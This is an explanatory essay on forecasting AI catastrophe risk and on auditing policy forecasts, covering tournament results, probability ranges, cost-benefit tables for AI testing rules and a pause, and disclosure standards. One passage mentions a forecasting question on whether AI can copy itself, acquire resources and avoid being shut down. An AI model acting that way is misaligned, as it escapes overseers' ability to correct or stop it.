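In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions that have been settled was not significantly correlated with their estimates of long-run risks. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates, and the correlations were all close to zero. It was testing an argument that defenders of numbers often make, which is that nobody has to wait until 2100 to judge these forecasts, because if AI keeps surprising some forecasters, perhaps we should trust their views on its dangers less.

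The test was not very sensitive. Many of the questions were about subjects such as hydrogen prices and carbon capture, and the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, so luck could hide a moderate link between accuracy and views on extinction. The result gives no support for using a good short-run record as evidence for a particular extinction estimate, though it doesn't prove that short-run accuracy is irrelevant.

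On the AI questions alone, the experts, who were the more worried group, did better because they underestimated progress less than the superforecasters did. Todd (2026) found the same pattern over the 18 months to October 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. This should lower our confidence in the superforecasters' 0.38%, because faster progress leaves less time to prepare. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. However, someone who is right about the speed of progress may still be wrong about whether people will keep control.

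Researchers can look for better questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and came up with 75 questions whose answers should change people's estimates of AI risk. But even a good question may achieve little. Karger says the best one in the adversarial collaboration would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap between the two groups by 2030.

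One of its questions was whether independent evaluators would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics said that this finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only a 1% chance. If these estimates are consistent, their estimate without the finding must be about 0.09%, since 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.09% is about 0.1%. They therefore saw a 99% chance that the answer would only lower their estimate from 0.1% to about 0.09%.

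Harford points out that we can observe smaller disasters, where the losses are money or a limited number of lives, and that we may learn something from them about larger risks. This works for asteroids because large and small ones follow the same physics. Large and small AI disasters may not be alike in that way. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure. A power failure caused by faulty AI would be little evidence of whether a superintelligent system would turn against people.

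Old forecasts don't show how well people can predict such risks either. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* examined predictions made at least ten years ahead and found few lessons. Many of the predictions were too vague to judge, such as one from 1964 about a data store with "wide access", and forecasters rarely said how confident they were. Tetlock's 25-year forecasts of nuclear proliferation avoid those problems, but they concern a kind of event that had already happened several times.

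AI could forecast far more questions than people can. But *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says nobody knows how far AI forecasters' success on ordinary questions extends to unusual ones. AI progress is itself hard to forecast. Alexander writes that top forecasters have underestimated it every year, and that in the summer of 2026, for example, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

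### Ranges, orders of magnitude and comparisons

Forecasters have several options between giving a single percentage and giving no number. For example, they can state a range, such as 1% to 10%, without saying which value in it is most likely. Philosophers and statisticians call this an imprecise probability, and treat the belief as a set of probabilities instead of one.

Giving a range avoids an arbitrary choice of how to average, which a single number can hide. A forecaster quoted by Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters with strong records, wavered between 0.2% and 20% on one possible precursor of an existential catastrophe, and considered taking the geometric average, which is 2%. The ordinary average is 10.1%, which would have the best expected score under a proper scoring rule if the forecaster thought the two values equally likely to be right. Readers who see only the final number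 can't tell that the other average would have made it about five times larger or smaller. However, a range has no ordinary Brier score, and it may not show which of two policies is better.

Giving only an order of magnitude, such as "between one in a thousand and one in a hundred", suits estimates that differ by factors of ten or more. Such ranges would still have separated the experts' 3% from the superforecasters' 0.38%. But the value of preventing a disaster varies tenfold within each range, so a budget based on the range could be far too large or too small.

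Forecasters can also use numbers solely to compare situations. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain abilities in biology. If both figures are ten times too high, the fivefold increase is still correct, and it is a good reason to watch for those abilities. But a government can't use that ratio alone to decide how much to spend on safeguards. An extra 1.2 percentage points of risk means 1,200 expected deaths a year, or only 120 if the figures are ten times too high.

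### When a range settles the choice

A decision-maker may need to know only whether the risk is above some threshold. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), for example, examines how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would tolerate in return for faster economic growth. When nobody can estimate the probability precisely, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends looking for measures that remain effective across plausible conditions.

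Suppose a government thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is between 1% and 10%, and values the loss at $20 trillion. It is considering testing rules that would cut the risk by a tenth, and a pause in AI development that would cut it by half. These figures are invented, and in practice the effect of each policy would be uncertain too.

| Policy | Cost | Expected benefit at 1% | Expected benefit at 10% | Risk at which it breaks even |
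|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing rules | $10 billion | $20 billion | $200 billion | 0.5% |
| Pause | $500 billion | $100 billion | $1 trillion | 5% |

The testing rules are worth their cost anywhere in the range, so the government doesn't need a more precise forecast to adopt them. But that conclusion depends on where the range starts. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, the rules would bring an expected benefit of only $7.6 billion, which is less than they cost. By starting its range at 1%, the government has rejected that estimate, and it should be able to explain why.

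The range doesn't settle whether to pause, because its midpoint, 5.5%, favors a pause and its geometric average, about 3.2%, counts against one. A government that wants to minimize its worst-case expected loss would pause, because at a 10% risk it would expect to lose $1.5 trillion with a pause and $2 trillion without one. That rule depends only on the highest estimate in the range, so anyone who could get a higher forecast included could change the policy.

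The value placed on the loss can matter more than the probability. If the government counts future generations and values the loss at $2,000 trillion, the pause breaks even at a 0.05% risk, so it is justified at every probability in the range. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that this reasoning can justify almost anything once the loss is large enough. But their own standard, that a policy should be worthwhile even if the risk is negligible, can rule out too much. It would reject the testing rules unless they had other benefits, even though they are worth their cost at any risk above 0.5%.

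With the original $20 trillion figure, more research helps decide on the pause only if it can show whether the risk is above or below 5%. Changing the estimate from 4% to 6% would reverse the decision, while changing it from 1% to 3% would not affect it. The evidence on AI extinction is far too weak to distinguish 4% from 6%.

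## How is an audit run, and what must publishers disclose?

A government that bases a policy on a range of 1% to 10% has to trust whoever supplied the range. Nobody can yet test whether that trust is deserved for forecasts of extinction. But most policy reports also contain forecasts about laws, companies and governments whose outcomes are known within a few years, and an outsider can audit those. Auditors should choose which claims to count before checking the outcomes, because an auditor who already knows what happened can make almost any forecaster look good or bad through that choice.

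### Before anyone looks at outcomes

An auditor starts by defining which body of work to audit, such as everything an institute published on AI and chips between 2023 and 2025. Without this step, the audit will mostly cover the successes and failures that people remember. An institute that guessed at random on 100 yes-or-no questions would get about 50 right and could advertise only those.

The auditor then saves a dated copy of every version of each report, along with its summary and press release. The Forecasting Research Institute changed its description of LEAP's 23% within weeks, so anyone who saved only the later version would have missed the claim that most readers saw. The State of AI Report avoids this problem by never editing a prediction after publication.

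Next, two people separately list every claim about the future, including those made in words rather than numbers. They need written rules for splitting compound claims and counting repeated ones, because readers disagree about how many claims a text contains. In *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, pairs of coders read plans that scientists had filed before doing their research, and agreed on the number of hypotheses in only 14% of cases.

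*Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) audited 14 documents by the publishers Stratfor and Jane's and the US intelligence agencies. The audit extracted 237 possible events, most of them in the Middle East and Africa. One document predicted that outside actors would probably not be a major driver of violence or stability in Iraq. A combined claim would have been impossible to settle, but Lehner and colleagues treated violence and stability as separate claims, and the prediction turned out wrong about violence and right about stability.

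For claims made in words, the auditor asks at least three readers what probability the text implies, not what they believe themselves. The three people who read all of Lehner's documents mostly agreed on which events the documents presented as more likely, but one reader's probabilities averaged 71% and another's 62%. The auditor can therefore use inferred probabilities to check whether a publisher's "likely" events happen more often than its "unlikely" ones, but not whether the publisher can tell 60% from 65%. Sometimes readers disagree so much that the text hardly makes a forecast at all. When a US assessment described Turkey as determined to eliminate a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq, readers put the chance that it would do so at 30%, 50% and 70%.

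Readers should do this before the outcomes are known. Lehner's readers worked in 2010 on documents from 2006 and 2007, so hindsight may have affected their answers. However, they read Stratfor's 2011 forecasts in March 2011.

The auditor also writes resolution criteria for each claim, including a deadline and the source used to resolve it. fp21 contrasts asking what will happen in the war between Russia and Ukraine, which is too vague to resolve, with asking whether the war will kill over 100,000 people in 2024. Even the second question needs a named source, because estimates of war deaths can differ by tens of thousands. Finally, the auditor chooses the baseline at this stage, so that the outcomes can't influence the choice.

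### Five claims from an invented report

Suppose a think tank publishes this paragraph in January 2027:

> There is a 63% chance that Chinese customs will report lower chip imports by value for 2027 than for 2026. US export controls will continue to slow China's progress in AI. Congress has a 35% chance of passing major AI legislation by the end of 2028. Japan's prime minister is unlikely to leave office before the end of 2027, but a new government in Tokyo could weaken its controls on chipmaking equipment.

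An auditor can score only two of the five claims, and one of those has no percentage.

| Claim | Can it be scored? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chip imports fall (63%) | Yes | Chinese customs publishes the totals |
| Export controls slow China's AI | No | It has no date or measure, and nobody can observe China's progress without the controls |
| Congress passes major AI legislation (35%) | No | "Major" could mean a licensing law or a research budget |
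| Japan's prime minister leaves office ("unlikely") | Yes | The event and date are clear, and readers can infer a probability |
| A new government weakens controls ("could") | No | "Could" fits almost any probability, and there is no date |

The auditor should also choose a currency for the claim about imports before the figures come out. Chinese customs reports trade in both yuan and dollars, and if the exchange rate moves, imports could fall in one currency and rise in the other. For the claim about Japan, suppose three readers infer 20%, 25% and 30%. Their average, 25%, will score 0.06 if the prime minister stays and 0.56 if not. An auditor who searched the report only for percent signs would have missed this claim and collected the useless 35% instead.

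The claim about Congress can be rewritten so that it can be scored:

> There is a __% chance that between February 1, 2027, and December 31, 2028, the United States enacts a federal law requiring developers to give a federal agency safety test results before they release any AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A provision in a larger law counts, but an executive order or voluntary agreement does not. The forecast is resolved using the text on Congress.gov.

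The percentage is blank because the 35% was for a vaguer event. If the authors had a dozen possible laws in mind, they might give this one only 10%. They have to supply the new number themselves, before Congress acts. If the auditor attached the old 35% to the new question, the score would depend as much on the auditor's choice of law as on the authors' judgment.

### Judging what happened

Two judges should decide each outcome separately, without seeing the publisher's probability. Lehner and colleagues gave their judges a list of events in the past tense, with no sign of whether the documents had predicted them. When both judges answered true or false, they agreed 79% of the time, but chance could account for much of that agreement. About 61% of the settled events counted as true, and two people guessing at random in that proportion would have agreed 53% of the time.

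If the two judges made mistakes independently and equally often, 79% agreement means each was wrong about 12% of the time. A forecaster who correctly gave every event 0% or 100% would then get a Brier score of about 0.12 when graded by one such judge, instead of a perfect 0. An audit therefore needs two judges, and a third to settle their disagreements.

The auditor also has to publish a list of the claims that nobody could settle. Lehner and colleagues could assign an outcome to only 187 of their 237 events. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, extracted 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports and could code only 2,013 of them. If a report's authors were vague whenever they were unsure, a score for its other claims is a poor measure of the whole report's accuracy.

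An auditor can check how much leaving out ambiguous outcomes affects a score by adding those forecasts back in. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) reports an excellent Brier score of 0.074 in a study of 1,514 Canadian forecasts, but that score excluded about 20% of the numerical forecasts because their outcomes were ambiguous. Including them, with unknown outcomes counted as 0.5 and partial ones as 0.25 or 0.75, worsened the score only to 0.090.

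That check was somewhat lenient. A 90% forecast scores 0.16 against an outcome of 0.5, but if the event was as likely to have happened as not, the forecast's expected score is 0.41, the average of 0.01 and 0.81. Correcting for this would worsen the overall score to roughly 0.13 or 0.14, which is still far better than always saying 50%.

The same list should include cancelled questions and the reason each was cancelled, because otherwise a publisher could quietly void questions it was about to score badly on. The auditor calculates scores only after completing all these steps.

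### Four verdicts instead of one grade

A single grade would hide the difference between a publisher whose forecasts are wrong and one whose forecasts nobody can check. It is more useful to sort a publisher's forecasts by subject and give each group one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision supported | On many settled questions, the published numbers beat rounded or shuffled versions of themselves | Good Judgment's superforecasters, to about ten points |
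| Precision unsupported, but direction informative | The forecasts beat the baseline, but coarser versions do about as well | Open Philanthropy's staff |
| No better than baseline | The record is large enough to reveal a useful advantage, and there is none | Tetlock's experts on changes of policy |
| Not testable | The claims are too vague, or too few have settled | A think tank analyst's single 35% chance of a chip ban |

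A verdict on precision should state how fine a distinction the audit tested. Superforecasters' ability to tell 60% from 70% doesn't show that they can tell 62% from 63%. "Unsupported" means only that the record gives no evidence for the finer digits, though a larger record might.

Overconfident forecasters can score worse than the base rate even when they know which events are likelier, so they need separate treatment. The auditor can use half of their past forecasts to estimate how far to move their probabilities towards 50%, then test the corrected probabilities on the other half. If these score better than the base rate, the original forecasts helped identify which events were likelier, and the publisher should apply the correction in future.

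All five claims in the invented paragraph are "not testable" for now. Three are too vague. The other two, about chip imports and Japan's prime minister, are clear, but two outcomes aren't enough to measure forecasting skill, so the auditor would have to pool these claims with the think tank's other forecasts.

### What publishers should disclose

Publishers could make most of this work unnecessary by printing a few facts beside each important forecast. For the rewritten claim about Congress, a good disclosure might look like this:

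| Item | Invented example | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact question | The full text above | Decide whether the event happened |
| Date of forecast | January 11–13, 2027 | Compare it with other forecasts made that week |
| Forecasters | Nine of our 14 US policy analysts, all volunteers | Ask whether the other five think differently |
| Spread | 5, 10, 10, 10, 15, 20, 25, 40 and 45% | See how much the analysts disagree |
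| Method of averaging | Median, 15% | Calculate the mean, which is 20% |
| Past record | Brier score of 0.12 on 80 questions about US laws, against 0.13 for the base rate | See that the analysts' advantage is small |
| What would change the number | 30% if a congressional committee approves such a bill by June 2028, 5% if none does | Check later whether the analysts updated as promised |

The last row also shows that the forecast assumes about a 40% chance that a committee approves a bill, since that is the chance at which the two cases average 15% (0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 5 = 15). A reader who thinks committee approval is much less likely can see where they disagree with the analysts.

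The think tank shouldn't build an argument on the difference between 15% and 20% when the answers ranged from 5% to 45% and the record is so modest. It should still publish the 15%, which readers can round themselves, because nobody can recover the individual answers from the word "unlikely".

### What US intelligence agencies already require

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, already requires some of these disclosures. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive known as ICD 203, requires analysts to use the seven-step scale of likelihood terms. They should also explain why they are uncertain, say how a judgment differs from earlier ones and, where appropriate, name signs that would change it. They should not avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong. According to *IC Analytic Standards*, the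 director reapproved the standards in June 2023.

ICD 203 also separates likelihood from confidence. An analyst may not write "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely", because that sentence mixes the chance of the attack with the quality of the evidence. The National Intelligence University reports that senior officials' questions revealed confusion over such sentences. A clearer version is "An attack is unlikely. We have high confidence in this judgment because several independent sources support it." AI policy reports could do the same. For example, a report could give a law a 15% chance of passing, then explain that confidence is low because Congress has never voted on anything similar.

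The directive requires much less precision than the disclosures above. "Likely" covers 55% to 80%, so if the event happens, the forecast's Brier score could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.20. Analysts could at least print the range next to the word. Readers' interpretations matched the official ranges much better when the text itself said "likely [55–80%]", according to an earlier experiment that Mandel and Irwin (2021) re-analyzed in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*. ICD 203 also doesn't require agencies to tell readers how accurate their earlier forecasts were.

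ODNI has the agencies review their reports against these standards, but the reviews look mainly at how analysts reason and write. *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) describes the official rating scale. For the standard called "Makes accurate judgments and assessments", reviewers rate a report's judgments as unclear, conditioned or unconditioned. A clear forecast could therefore get the top rating and still turn out to be wrong.

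Those ratings are also unreliable when only one person gives them. Marcoci and colleagues had 15 trained raters apply a version of the scale to 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement, a single rater's reliability was 0.37, which counts as poor. It rose to 0.50 for the average of two raters and 0.61 for three, so Marcoci and colleagues recommend using at least three. The raters were humanities researchers rather than intelligence professionals, but real reports are harder to judge than invented ones.

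These reviews should arguably cover outcomes too, because fp21 cites research in which people forecast better when they expected to be judged on accuracy rather than process. A government office can do this. Analysts in the Canadian unit attached numbers to their forecasts for about six years, and the scores showed that the forecasts were too cautious.

Mandel and Barnes found that moving the forecasts further from 50% would have cut the calibration error from 0.016 to 0.002. They chose the size of the correction using the same forecasts they tested it on, so it might work less well on new ones. The correction also turned every 90% into 100%. No office should publish a forecast of 100%, because the logarithmic penalty is infinite if it turns out wrong.

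American attempts have not lasted as long. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) reports that the National Intelligence Council announced another trial of a crowd forecasting platform in 2022, after earlier efforts to make such platforms permanent had failed.

### Why few organizations keep score

The time an audit takes is an obstacle, though a modest one for a large institute. If two people each spend ten minutes per claim on extraction and resolution criteria, and two judges each spend half an hour on the outcome, an audit of 100 claims would take about 133 hours, or between three and four weeks of one person's time. A publisher that writes the criteria along with the forecast saves much of this time. An auditor with fewer resources can take a random sample of claims, as long as nobody replaces the difficult ones. AI systems can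 help list claims, but neither a model whose training data includes the outcomes nor a person who knows them should infer what a vague forecast meant.

Some forecasts have to stay confidential because they draw on secret sources or would embarrass an ally. An office can still score them internally and publish only the totals. To prove that it didn't rewrite the forecasts afterwards, it can publish a cryptographic hash of the file that holds them, a short code that would change if anyone altered the text. The file must contain all the office's forecasts for the period. If each forecast had its own hash, the office could predict both a war and no war, then reveal only the correct forecast.

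Keeping score can also tempt forecasters to choose easy questions. The State of AI Report points out that predicting "nothing unusual happens" would score well without telling readers anything. Comparing scores with the base rate removes most of the incentive to do this, since the base rate does equally well on such questions, but it doesn't make the questions useful. At a conference covered by Harvard Kennedy School, Ezra Karger argued that researchers should start from what policymakers want to know. An institute could let the officials who read its reports choose half of its questions. Auditors can also have experts rate each forecast's difficulty and importance, as Mandel and Barnes did, and report the scores for important questions separately.

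The hardest objection to answer is that scoring forecasts punishes those who give numbers. An institute that publishes 70% and turns out wrong has visibly failed, while a rival that wrote "a real possibility" can claim to have been right either way. Mandel and Barnes suspect that intelligence agencies may be apprehensive about what a scorecard would reveal. Many forecasters also have a sincere reason for using words. Writers of forecasting documents told Lehner and colleagues that strict clarity would stop them from saying what they meant. "Backing down", for instance, conveys that a government accepted less than it wanted, which is hard to capture in a yes-or-no question.

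An auditor should cover every major publisher on a subject, because auditing only those that publish numbers would increase the penalty for publishing them. The auditor should infer probabilities for verbal forecasts and report what share of each publisher's claims nobody could test. Before the outcomes are known, the auditor can send each publisher the probabilities that readers inferred and give it a month to correct them, for example by saying that "a real possibility" meant 30%. If the publisher doesn't reply, the audit uses the readers' number, so the publisher can't choose its meaning after the outcome is known.
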